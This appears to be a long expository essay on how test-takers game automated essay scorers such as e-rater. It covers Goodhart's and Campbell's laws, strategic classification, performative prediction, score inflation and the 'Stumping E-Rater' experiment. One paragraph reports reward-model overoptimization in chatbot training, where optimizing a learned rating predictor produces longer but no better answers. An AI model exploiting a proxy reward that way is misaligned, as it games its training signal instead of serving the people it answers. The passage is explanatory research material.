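In practice, agreement statistics may be even less sensitive, because companies usually calculate them before candidates can learn how a new scoring program works. Agreement is still a standard check. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR hybrid scoring study* (2024) included exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa among its measures for evaluating automated scoring of the state's school tests.

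If human and automated marks reflect the same skill, they should relate to independent measures in similar ways. Barkaoui and Woodworth describe a 2000 study by Powers and others in which e-rater scores correlated slightly less strongly than human marks with every outside indicator of writing ability, though the indicators that correlated most strongly with one also did so with the other. In a 2012 study of the TOEFL, e-rater and human marks on the independent writing task had similar correlations with scores on the reading, listening and speaking sections. On the integrated task, where candidates must use material from a reading passage and a lecture, e-rater's correlations were all lower, as we would expect of a program that measures language better than content. But these correlations describe whole groups of writers, so a few people gaming the program would barely change them.

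Cronbach and Meehl described a more direct check in 1955, which is to test people again under different conditions. They mention studies in which people answered a questionnaire after being told either to tell the truth or to make themselves look good to an employer. If the instruction changes the scores a great deal, researchers can infer less about the person from them. For an essay scorer, researchers could ask the same people to write the best essay they can and then the essay that will get the highest mark from the program, and have human readers mark both.

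## Why the prediction weakens when test-takers respond to it

Among people writing in good faith, features such as length predict human marks because both depend on skill. But a test-taker who learns that length earns marks can lengthen an essay by repeating points or adding memorised filler, which raises the machine's score without any gain in skill. A human reader would still give the same mark, provided the filler neither impressed nor annoyed them.

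Developers run into a similar problem when they train chatbots with a program that predicts how people will rate each answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both good and long, so the program may learn to predict higher ratings for longer answers. If the developers then favour answers with high predicted ratings, they get longer answers that are no better.

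### A model with one feature

How much the prediction weakens depends on who changes the feature and by how much. Suppose that skill, *s*, has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 among the test-takers. The program measures one feature, *x* = *s* + *e*, where *e* covers everything else that affects the feature, such as a wordy style or slow typing, and has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.75. Because *e* is uncorrelated with skill, the variances add, so *x* has a variance of 1 + 0.75² = 1.5625 and a standard deviation of 1.25. Dividing the covariance of *x* and *s*, which is 1, by the product of their standard deviations gives a correlation of 1/(1 × 1.25) = .80.

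Now let each person add an amount *g* by gaming, so that *x* = *s* + *e* + *g*. The last column of the table gives the chance that the more skilled of two randomly chosen writers gets the higher score, assuming all the quantities follow bell curves.

| Amount added, *g* | Variance of *x* | Correlation of *x* with skill | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.56 | .80 | 80% |
| The same for everyone | 1.56 | .80 | 80% |
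| Unrelated to skill, standard deviation 1 | 2.56 | .62 | 71% |
| More by weaker writers, *g* = −0.5*s* | 0.81 | .55 | 69% |
| More by stronger writers, *g* = +0.5*s* | 2.81 | .89 | 85% |

If everyone adds the same amount, all scores rise but the gap between any two writers stays the same, so the correlation does too. If the amounts vary independently of skill, they act as extra noise. The covariance is still 1, but the standard deviation of *x* rises to 1.60, and 1/1.60 = .62. If weaker writers add more, their gaming cancels half of the effect of skill, leaving *x* = 0.5*s* + *e*. The covariance falls to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.90, for a correlation of .55. (The formula has the strongest writers removing words, but everyone could add a further constant amount without affecting the result.)

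Gaming damages the ranking only when test-takers game by different amounts, and even then the ranking can improve if the stronger writers game more. Those writers would probably vary in how much they game, though. Adding variation with a standard deviation of 1 to the last row lowers its correlation from .89 to .77, slightly below its starting value.

The same arithmetic applies as a trick spreads. Suppose the trick adds 2 units to *x* and knowing it is unrelated to skill. The correlation is .72 when 10% of test-takers use the trick, .62 when half do, .72 again at 90%, and .80 when everyone does. A trick therefore harms the ranking most when about half of test-takers know it. Two problems remain even when everyone uses it. If the pass mark stays the same, some people who would have failed before will pass. And if the scale stops at 6, scores pile up at the top, which makes the ranking less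 accurate.

Nobody can observe skill directly, so a testing company would see the damage as lower agreement between human and machine scores. On GRE issue essays, even a perfect scorer would correlate at only about .86 with a single human reader. If we treat what the readers have in common as skill, and assume gaming doesn't affect the human marks, the correlation between machine and human scores would be .80 × .86 = .69 before gaming. It would fall to .54 if gaming is unrelated to skill, and to .48 if weaker writers game more. Even with gaming, skill still causes some of the variation in machine scores, so the scores could pass Borsboom's causal test of validity while ranking people much less accurately.

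### Refitting changes the incentive

A company that notices the drop can collect new essays with human marks and refit its weights. With a single feature *x* whose average is zero, the best prediction of skill is *x* times a weight, which equals the covariance of skill and *x* divided by the variance of *x*. Before gaming, the weight is 1/1.5625 = .64. When the amounts test-takers add to *x* are unrelated to skill and have a standard deviation of 1, the weight is 1/2.5625 = .39.

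The new weight suits the essays people wrote under the old one. But each added unit now earns .39 instead of .64, so some people will pad less. If gaming shrinks in proportion to the weight, its standard deviation falls to .39/.64 = 0.61. The variance of *x* is then 1.93, and the next refit gives a weight of .52. This higher weight makes padding more attractive again, and the following refit gives .45.

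When weaker writers add more, refitting only changes the weight from .64 to .5/.8125 = .62, although the correlation has dropped from .80 to .55. Someone who monitored only the weights would miss the problem. The narrower spread of *x* would be a better clue.

Some scoring programs, such as e-rater, rescale their scores to match the spread of human marks. If such a program used only one feature, the rescaling would undo any cut in that feature's weight. Real programs use several, so a feature's influence depends on its weight relative to the others. Refitting shifts weight from the features that test-takers are gaming to those they have left alone, which may then become the next targets.

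### Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

Two well-known laws from the 1970s describe this kind of breakdown. One comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who said of monetary policy in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". According to what appears to be his own later account, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), he meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", but economic relationships had broken down most severely for the quantities that the authorities chose as targets.

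Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law is about genuine regularities, not spurious ones. These regularities hold under the institutions that exist when the data are collected, and may fail when those institutions change. The correlation between essay length and human marks is genuine in this sense. The more familiar version of the law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

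The psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on evaluating social programmes, wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes" it is supposed to monitor (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). In one of his examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, contractors who were paid according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test taught the answers to specific test questions. Campbell thought that such tests could be good indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value when the scores became the goal.

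The second half of Campbell's law goes beyond Goodhart's law. If a school teaches padding, the scores become less informative, and the pupils also lose time they could have spent learning to write. Both laws implicitly depend on people knowing, or being able to guess, how someone will use the indicator, and on the indicator being easier to change than what it stands for. Neither law predicts how large the damage will be, and in two of the cases in the table the ranking is not damaged at all.

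### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures into four types.

- *Regressional* failure comes from noise. In the model without gaming, a writer with an *x* of 2.5 has an expected skill of only .64 × 2.5 = 1.6, because a very high score usually owes something to luck. No imperfect measure avoids this.
- *Extremal* failure occurs when a relationship learned in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. A program trained on essays of 200 to 600 words may be badly wrong about one of 2,000 words.
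- *Causal* failure occurs when whoever relies on the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the goal. In one example, a teacher changes students' grades, which teaches them nothing and makes the grades less informative.
- *Adversarial* failure involves people whose goals differ from those of whoever relies on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law here, along with the possibly legendary story of colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

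Padding an essay is adversarial, because test-takers want a high score while the testing company wants an accurate one. It also involves a causal failure, because the writer sets the feature directly, and may lead to an extremal one if the essay becomes unusually long. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the types often occur together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial type is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional type doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection fits the model well, because noise is why the correlation starts at .80 instead of 1, whereas Goodhart's law concerns what happens to the correlation afterwards.

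The classification doesn't account for how difficult gaming is, so it cannot predict how much gaming will occur. In the adversarial cases, it assumes that people know which measure is in use.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the severity of the failure depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the measure further does not help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. The strong form is more likely when the tail is long.

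Extreme cases matter especially when a test is used to pick out the best candidates. Suppose that 5% of test-takers, regardless of skill, have memorised enough text to add 4 units to *x*, and the rest add nothing. The correlation across all test-takers is .66, slightly higher than the .62 in the table. But about four fifths of the top-scoring 5% used memorised text. The average skill in that top group is about 0.6, compared with 1.65 without gaming and 1.3 when everyone's gaming varies with a standard deviation of 1. Human-machine agreement across all test-takers would not show how much worse the selection is in this case.

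### Setting a pass mark that allows for gaming

A designer can plan for test-takers' responses if they are predictable. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the interaction as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. In its opening example, a school admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number correlates highly with success at school. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

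Jury moves first by publishing a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change people's features, but each change reduces Contestant's payoff by an amount both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will make a change that secures acceptance if it reduces the payoff by less than 2. Jury wants the final decisions to be correct for people's original features.

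Suppose the people who deserve to pass an essay test are exactly those who would naturally write more than 400 words. Suppose also that every 100 extra words take 1 unit of effort and that passing is worth 2 units, so candidates will add anything short of 200 words to pass. If the pass mark is 400 words, everyone who would naturally write more than 200 passes. If the company raises it to 600, everyone who would naturally write more than 400 passes, with padding if necessary, while the others don't find it worth the effort. Every decision is then correct, but most of the deserving candidates have to pad their essays. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can come as close as desired to the best possible rule for a broad class of cost functions, in which the cost of moving from one state to another is the difference between values assigned to the two states.

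The solution assumes that adding words takes everyone the same effort. A coached candidate who can add words with half the effort will add up to 400, and so can pass the 600-word test with a natural length of just over 200. No single pass mark is right for both coached and uncoached candidates. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It classified more accurately than a standard method even when its assumptions about effort were considerably wrong and there was only a little gaming, although the gaming was simulated.

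More complicated cost functions make the problem much harder to solve. Hardt and colleagues showed that approximating the best rule is NP-hard for costs that behave like distances, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, is also hard. No efficient algorithm can always find one unless P and PLS, two classes of computational problems that researchers believe are different, turn out to be the same.

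Costs may also depend on the scoring rule itself. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) considers rules that create markets. In testing, a scorer that favours certain phrases gives coaching companies a reason to sell them, and competition could make them cheap. The simple model also leaves out the risk of being caught, which *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes adding in the form of audits. In an essay test, a second human reader could serve as the audit.

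The other assumption is that Contestant knows the rule. Testing companies often keep theirs secret, but Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the results. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) drops the assumption and has people respond to a set of possible rules. In this model, they prepare for the worst case and are willing to work to guarantee acceptance. A candidate who suspects that length or rare words might count would then add both if acceptance were worth the effort, and neither otherwise. Keeping the rule vague could therefore increase or reduce gaming.

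*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) gives an argument for publishing the scoring algorithm. In its model, some features contribute to quality and others merely correlate with it, and better candidates can improve the contributing features with less effort. Publishing the algorithm reduces the weight of the merely correlated features. Candidates then compete harder on the features that contribute to quality, where the better ones have the advantage, so the benefit doesn't depend on people gaming less. This resembles the trick that does no harm to the ranking once everyone knows it, but publishing helps only if the scorer measures some features that contribute to quality.

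Real people may not calculate the way Contestant does. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people's manipulation departs substantially from the rational response. It replaces that response with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks. Gaming also depends on the form of the scoring rule. E-rater's weighted sum is linear, so an extra unit of a feature always changes the score by the same amount. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) finds that nonlinear rules lead to qualitatively different gaming, which is hard to foresee by inspecting the rule. It leaves tests on real people to future work. The theory is therefore better at showing which gaming would be worthwhile than at predicting what a particular group of candidates will do.

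### Whether repeated refitting settles down

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence what they predict. For example, when a traffic app reports an empty road, drivers go there and fill it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general framework for machine learning in which the distribution of the data depends on the model in use, rather than coming from a fixed population.

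They distinguish performatively stable models from performatively optimal ones. A model is stable if it is the best one for the data people produce in response to it, so refitting would leave it unchanged. A model is optimal if no other model would have a smaller error after people responded to that other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it, even when a different model would do better.

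In the one-feature example, the refitted weights .64, .39, .52 and .45 settle toward about .47. Each refit overshoots that value, but the distance from it roughly halves each time. The weights settle because the response is fairly mild. If people gamed the feature three times as strongly at every weight, the refits would eventually alternate between .50 and .14. The higher weight would lead to so much gaming that the next refit would lower it to .14. People would then stop gaming the feature, which would make it informative again and raise its weight at the following refit.

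Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most that the distribution of data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and β measures how strongly changes in the data affect the slope of the error. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value. If the condition fails, there may be no stable model. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 whenever it is above, so refitting alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely.

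The framework assumes that similar models lead to similar behaviour, but it doesn't assume a particular cost function or that people know the rule. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, whatever came before it, which is doubtful for a test. A candidate who has memorised a page of filler still knows it after the testing company lowers the weight on length, and a coaching company can keep its materials. The basic framework therefore probably makes gaming look easier to reverse than it is, though researchers have extended it in many ways.

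Accurate predictions after deployment don't prove that a model is good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can be right on average for every combination of features and predictions, in the data that result from using it, and still have the largest error of any model in the comparison. If essays with a machine score of 4 also averaged a 4 from human readers, the company still wouldn't know whether another set of weights would have led people to write essays that revealed more about their skill.

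### Giving a feature less weight than it seems to deserve

A company could choose its weight with the response in mind instead of waiting for refits to settle. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that it should then give manipulable data less weight than the stable rule does. In their model, people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if the data didn't count, and in their gaming ability. The observed data are

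*x* = natural action + *m* × weight × gaming ability,

where *m* reflects how easy the data are to manipulate, or how much is at stake. The designer wants to estimate the natural action alone.

The second term comes from assuming that adding an amount *a* takes effort equal to *a*²/(2*m* × gaming ability), so each further unit takes more effort than the last. A person keeps adding until the effort for the next unit equals its reward, which happens when *a* equals *m* × weight × gaming ability. People know the weight before they act. The designer knows how gaming ability varies across the population but doesn't know any individual's.

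In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, natural action and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally, and *m* is 1. A naive designer who has only seen ungamed data chooses a weight of 1. The stable weight is about .68, and the best weight is about .59. If the designer uses .59 and then refits to the new data, the new estimate is .74, because people are gaming less and the data have become more informative. The designer has to stay at .59 anyway, since raising the weight to .74 would bring the gaming back.

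A weight of .59 is better than the stable weight of .68 because even a small cut in the weight reduces gaming, and the improvement in the data outweighs the error that the cut adds. The cut adds very little error because the stable weight already minimises the error for the data it produces, and the error curve is almost flat near its minimum.

The same reasoning applies to the one-feature essay model, which differs from theirs in including the noise *e*. The error in the table is the mean squared difference between predicted and true skill. It would be 1 if the program ignored the essays and predicted the average skill for everyone.

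| Rule | Weight | Standard deviation of gaming | Correlation with skill | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight, before gaming | .64 | 0 | .80 | .36 |
| Original weight, after gaming | .64 | 1.00 | .62 | .77 |
| Weight on which refits settle | .47 | 0.74 | .69 | .53 |
| Best weight, if the company keeps to it | .42 | 0.65 | .71 | .51 |

Most of the improvement here comes from refitting, and deliberate underweighting adds little. Underweighting can matter far more when weaker writers game more. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case where natural action and gaming ability have a nearly perfect negative correlation. The stable rule is then hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best rule is almost perfectly accurate. For tests, though, they expect a positive correlation, because richer families can pay for both better schooling and better test preparation.

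Frankel and Kartik stress that information is lost because people respond unequally to incentives. In their model, test preparation makes admissions less accurate only when some students have better access to it than others. Another of their papers, *Muddled Information* (2019), finds that as the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their ability to game the measure and less about what they would have done without the incentive. Additional observers raise the stakes, so they can make the actions less informative to the existing observers. If ten more universities begin to require an essay score, the score may become less informative to a university that already required it.

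Gaming wastes effort even when it preserves the ranking. If people with more skill can always raise the feature with less effort, and differ in no other way, scores can still reveal skill exactly, but everyone spends effort on raising them. Frankel and Kartik's *How Wasteful is Signaling?* shows that, in a certain class of cases, this competition uses up a share of the benefits equal to *B*/(*B* + *S*). *B* measures how steeply the reward rises as others think better of a person, and *S* measures how steeply the effort required falls as skill rises. If the two are equal, half of the benefits are wasted.

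Underweighting requires a designer who can commit to a rule that looks wrong on current data. A single large testing company might manage this, but Frankel and Kartik point out that a college competing with many others gains by giving test scores the full weight that current data support. When all the colleges do this, their admissions become less accurate. The usual criteria for approving an essay scorer create similar pressure, because they measure agreement on essays already written. In the example, refitting at a weight of .42 would give a weight of .50, which would predict better on those essays.

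When a score combines several features, Frankel and Kartik's results suggest cutting the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. For an essay scorer, these presumably include length and rare words, which are also among the best predictors of marks when people write in good faith. The advice changes if the designer values what people do to raise their scores. A school that wants its students to work harder might prefer a higher weight, even if it made scores less accurate, provided that the work they did for the test also made them better writers.

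## Gaming, coaching and learning told apart

If a school puts more weight on a test to make its students work harder, the result depends on what they work at. On a typing test that counts correct words per minute, the easiest way to raise a score is to become a better typist, so publishing the scoring rule does no harm and pressure to do well helps. With an essay scorer based on length, publishing the rule could do harm and pressure may not help, because students can lengthen their essays either by learning to develop an argument or by memorising filler.

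Gaming means raising a score by a strategy that neither uses nor builds the construct. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) call this a construct-irrelevant response strategy in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*. Hughes and Clesham (2024), in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, a paper from the testing company Pearson, write that such a strategy "bypasses or obscures the skill the test was intended to measure".

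Hughes and Clesham treat gaming as a matter of degree. Strategies differ in how far they depart from the skill the test is meant to measure, how much they misrepresent the candidate's ability and whether the candidate means to deceive. For example, some candidates in Pearson's speaking test put on a British accent or talk like a robot because a coach has told them that the program gives higher scores for it. They aren't trying to cheat, and the advice may not work.

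Trained raters often disagree about what counts as gaming. When two of Pearson's raters independently judged whether each of 2,000 essays was gamed with memorised text, they agreed on 76.5%. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because one rater had seen more memorised texts than the other.

### Seven kinds of test preparation

In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2001), Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton proposed a classification of test preparation, which Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, later set out as seven types. They were writing about school tests, but the types also apply to essay tests.

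| Type | Example for an essay test | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Working more effectively | A teacher finds a better way to teach students to answer objections | Real gains |
| Teaching more | The school adds a weekly writing lesson | Real gains, up to a point |
| Working harder | Students revise more drafts | Real gains, unless the workload becomes excessive |
| Reallocation | Lessons move from research papers to timed essays | Real gains, inflation or both |
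| Alignment | The school rewrites its syllabus to match the test's standards | Real gains, inflation or both |
| Coaching | Students learn to stop at three main points because the program gives no credit for a fourth | Usually inflation or wasted time |
| Cheating | A candidate obtains the question in advance | Inflation |

Inflation here means a rise in scores without a matching rise in skill. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, illustrates it with a magazine publisher who tests applicants' vocabulary on a sample of 40 words. If someone teaches every applicant those 40 words on the way in, nearly all of them get high scores, and those who paid attention outscore those who didn't, even if their vocabularies are smaller. Nothing is wrong with the test or the words. Koretz also warns that alignment, which many people think protects against inflation, is only a form of reallocation. Its effect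 depends on how important the material is that teachers cut to make room.

Reallocation and coaching inflate scores in different ways. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, describes a test as a combination of elements, each with two weights. The test weight is how strongly the element affects the score, and the inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Suppose people read an essay score as half argument and half vocabulary, but the program measures only vocabulary. A student who reallocates study time from argument to vocabulary might gain 10 points in vocabulary and lose 10 in argument. The score would rise by 10 even though the average of the two skills stayed the same.

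That student does know more words. Coaching can also make students seem better than they are even at the skill the test covers. In Koretz's example, a test-preparation book advises students to memorise common sets of whole numbers that satisfy Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. Students can then answer questions about right-angled triangles without being able to use the theorem.

Score inflation is therefore broader than gaming. The student who studied vocabulary wasn't gaming the test, because they improved at part of the skill being tested, but the score still overstates what they can do. Coaching isn't always gaming either. A short lesson on an unfamiliar answer sheet can make scores more accurate by removing a difficulty unrelated to the skill.

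### Checking gains against a second test

Koretz's "acid test" of preparation is whether the gains carry over to other measures of the skill and to life outside school. Researchers check this with an audit test, which covers similar skills but gives teachers little reason to prepare students for it. If students have learned more, their scores should rise on both tests.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, checked the Texas state test against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for students or schools. Students had to pass the state test to graduate, and its results affected teachers' and principals' appraisals. The state published the questions each year and used very similar ones the next.

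Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas state test rose by .31 to .49 of a standard deviation, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by .13 for white students and .15 for students of colour, so more than half of the gain on the state test did not appear on NAEP. Some learning did take place, since fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose considerably more in Texas than in the country as a whole, although the gains on the state test were larger still.

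The two tests may differ in content, and students may not try hard on a test that has no consequences. Low effort should be about the same every year, so it would have little effect on a comparison of gains. A difference in content is harder to rule out in Texas than in Kentucky, where the legislature required the state test to follow NAEP's specifications. Koretz reports that fourth-grade reading scores in Kentucky rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test but did not rise on NAEP.

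Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Among individual students, state mathematics scores correlated at .46 to .48 with the other tests. But when they compared school averages, these correlations fell to between −.07 and .03, although the averages on the other three tests correlated with one another at .71 to .88. We would expect this if some schools prepared students for the state test much more intensively than others. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from 20 schools that did not represent the state, and they did not observe what caused the differences.

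A good audit of an essay scorer might have students write an untimed paper in another genre and have people grade it. Having people regrade the same essays would miss padding that also impresses human readers. An audit can't show whether students neglected part of the skill or learned a trick, so researchers also need to look at how the students prepared.

### When a scoring rule can make practice worthwhile

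Audits detect inflation after it has happened. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study whether a designer can choose a scoring rule that leads people to put effort into useful activities in the first place. They don't recommend a score that nobody can influence, because it would give people no reason to learn.

In their model, a student divides a fixed amount of time among several activities. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the hours spent on each, the value of a feature is

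*F* = *f*(α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + …),

where each α is the amount that an hour of the activity contributes to the feature, and *f* is an increasing function, possibly with diminishing returns. The designer sees the features but not the hours, and combines the features into a score. The student then divides the time in whatever way gives the highest score.

Suppose a student can practise developing arguments or memorise filler. An hour of practice adds 2 units of length and 1 relevant reason to an essay, while an hour of memorising adds 3 units of length and no reasons. For simplicity, assume that every hour of the same activity adds the same amount and that the program can recognise relevant reasons.

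| Weight on length | Weight on reasons | Gain from an hour of practice | Gain from an hour of memorising | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Memorising |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | Memorising |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Practice |

If the program measures only length, changing the weight given to length makes no difference, because 40 minutes of memorising always adds as much length as an hour of practice. Once the program also measures reasons, practice is better whenever reasons have more weight than length.

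Adding a feature doesn't help if students can fake it quickly too. Suppose the student can also memorise ready-made reasons that seem relevant to almost any question, at a rate of 4 an hour. Then 40 minutes of filler and 15 minutes of ready-made reasons add as much to the features as an hour of practice, with five minutes left over, so no weights can make practice the better choice. If the student can memorise only 2 such reasons an hour, matching the hour of practice takes 70 minutes, and practice is best whenever the weight on reasons is between 1 and 2 times the weight on length.

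Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some mixture of other activities can produce at least the same feature values as practice in less time, no scoring rule under which higher values never lower the score will lead students to practise. If no such mixture exists, a simple weighted sum of the features can. In their example, a course is graded on a test and homework. An hour of studying raises both results by 2 units, an hour of cheating raises only the test by 3, and an hour of copying raises only the homework by 3. Cheating or copying is the quickest way to raise either result alone, but matching an hour of study takes 80 minutes of cheating and copying combined, so balanced weights make studying worthwhile.

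If no weighted sum of an essay's features can encourage practice, a more elaborate formula using the same features won't either. The designer then needs a feature that practice raises and that gaming raises only slowly. As with deliberate underweighting, the weights that work best may not be those that best fit essays already written.

The theorem covers one student, or many who are alike, and assumes that students calculate perfectly. Suppose another student in the two-activity example can memorise 5 units of length an hour. Practice is worthwhile for that student only when reasons have more than three times the weight of length. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully know the scoring rule.

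### Four hard cases

Studying rare words can be learning or gaming. A student who finds out what *egregious* means and when it fits has gained part of the skill being tested if the test measures writing in general, but hardly any of it if the test measures argument. Replacing every *many* with *myriad* is gaming in both cases. A student who learns 40 impressive words and uses them correctly in every essay falls in between. As with Koretz's vocabulary test, the student knows those words, but anyone who treats them as a sample of the student's whole vocabulary will overestimate it.

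Writing a longer essay counts as learning if the extra words add a reason or an example, and as gaming if they repeat what the essay has already said. The definition of the construct matters most for a student who practises typing and so writes more of everything, because faster typing is relevant to a test of fluent writing but not to a test of argument.

The evidence on whether length deserves credit is mixed. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,389 timed English essays by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. Length correlated at only .36 with English proficiency. Proficiency and background variables explained 38% of the variation in trained raters' marks, and adding length raised this to 62%. The extra 24 percentage points could be a bias towards long essays. But the study measured proficiency by school grades, reading,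 listening and students' opinions of their own writing, so length may also have stood in for writing skills that these measures missed.

In a second study, 84 trainee teachers marked essays chosen so that length was unrelated to the trained raters' marks. The trainees gave the long essays lower marks, especially the weak ones. The trained raters may have been too generous to long essays, or the trainees may have been too harsh on them. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that the value of length depends on the genre, since an argument needs room and an email should be brief.

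Whether drilling the five-paragraph essay counts as learning depends on what the test is meant to measure, more so than in the other cases. E-rater's organisation feature compares essays with this pattern. For a test of short, timed arguments, the pattern is a reasonable part of the skill, and a beginner who learns to state a position and support it has learned something useful. If people read the score as a measure of writing in general, the drill is at best reallocation. A suitable audit would be a task that the pattern doesn't fit, such as a letter of complaint or a long research paper. Drilling should improve a student's performance on that task only if it taught the student to organise ideas rather than just fill five slots.

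Whether memorising linking phrases counts as learning depends less on how good writing is defined, because almost any definition includes showing how ideas are connected. Hughes and Clesham expect phrases such as "in conclusion" and say that an essay without any would be less coherent, but they don't accept long memorised passages. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) studied shell language, the stock wording that writers use to frame their claims. They ran a detection program on more than 200,000 GRE essays and had a selection of them marked again, but found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. A student can memorise "on the contrary" in a minute, but using it well requires a sentence that contradicts the one before, which a program that only counts such phrases can't check for.

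## Essays written to fool the scorer

The more a trick can raise an essay's score, the more tempting it is to use. Researchers have tested how much tricks can raise scores from e-rater, an automated essay scorer. In the first tests, people who knew how the program worked wrote essays to mislead it. In later experiments, researchers put rarer words into ordinary test essays and submitted computer-generated nonsense.

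### Writers who knew how e-rater worked

The first experiment used an early version of e-rater. This version could extract 50 to 60 features from an essay but usually kept only the 8 to 12 that best predicted human marks on a given prompt (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000, *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*). Some features measured sentence structure, such as the number of subordinate clauses. Others detected cue words that often mark the steps of an argument, such as *in summary* and *certainly*. The program also measured topical vocabulary, but word count was not itself a feature.

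Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited people to write essays that e-rater would mark wrongly. The 27 writers included students, professors of linguistics and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. They received GRE prompts and a description of e-rater's techniques, including particular cue words. The researchers asked for two essays on each prompt, one that e-rater would mark too high and one too low, along with the writer's reasons. Two trained readers marked the 63 essays without knowing what each writer intended.

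According to the account in Wendler and Bridgeman, the two readers' marks correlated at .82 with each other but at .42 and .37 with e-rater's. The companion study from 2000 provides a baseline because its essays came from prospective graduate students who were not trying to fool e-rater.

| Agreement | Good-faith essays | Essays meant to mislead e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, same mark | 68% | 52% |
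| Two readers, within one point | 99% | 92% |
| E-rater and a reader, same mark | 48% | 34% |
| E-rater and a reader, within one point | 94% | 65% |

On a six-point scale, two raters marking at random would be within a point of each other 44% of the time. E-rater's 65% is closer to that figure than to its usual 94%. The human readers also agreed less often than usual, perhaps because a marking guide is hard to apply to an essay written badly on purpose.

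The correlation between readers fell only slightly, from about .84 to .82, because the trick essays varied more in quality. The standard deviation of the readers' marks was about 1.5, compared with 1.0 to 1.1 in the earlier study, and a wider spread raises the correlation between raters who disagree by the same amounts. This makes e-rater's low correlations more striking. The 2000 study reports a correlation of .74 between e-rater and human marks, but it added up the marks from two essays and four human readings. This averages out some of the error, so the correlation for one essay and one reader would have been lower.

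The writers expected e-rater to overrate 30 of the essays, and it overrated 26 of them. It gave 20 of those at least one point more than the readers did, and eight at least two points more. The writers expected it to underrate another 24, but it underrated only 10 of them, by two points at most. They made no prediction for the other nine essays. Getting too low a mark was harder, probably because a writer can add cue words and complicated sentences to a bad essay at will, whereas a good essay almost inevitably contains some connecting words and the vocabulary of its topic.

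Repetition produced the largest scoring gaps. One successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Another was to repeat a single paragraph with a slightly different first sentence, a few new key words and the other sentences reordered. E-rater did not count words, but repetition probably worked because each copy added clauses and cue words without changing the proportions of the vocabulary. Rambling or illogical essays also scored too high if they used relevant words and complex sentences.

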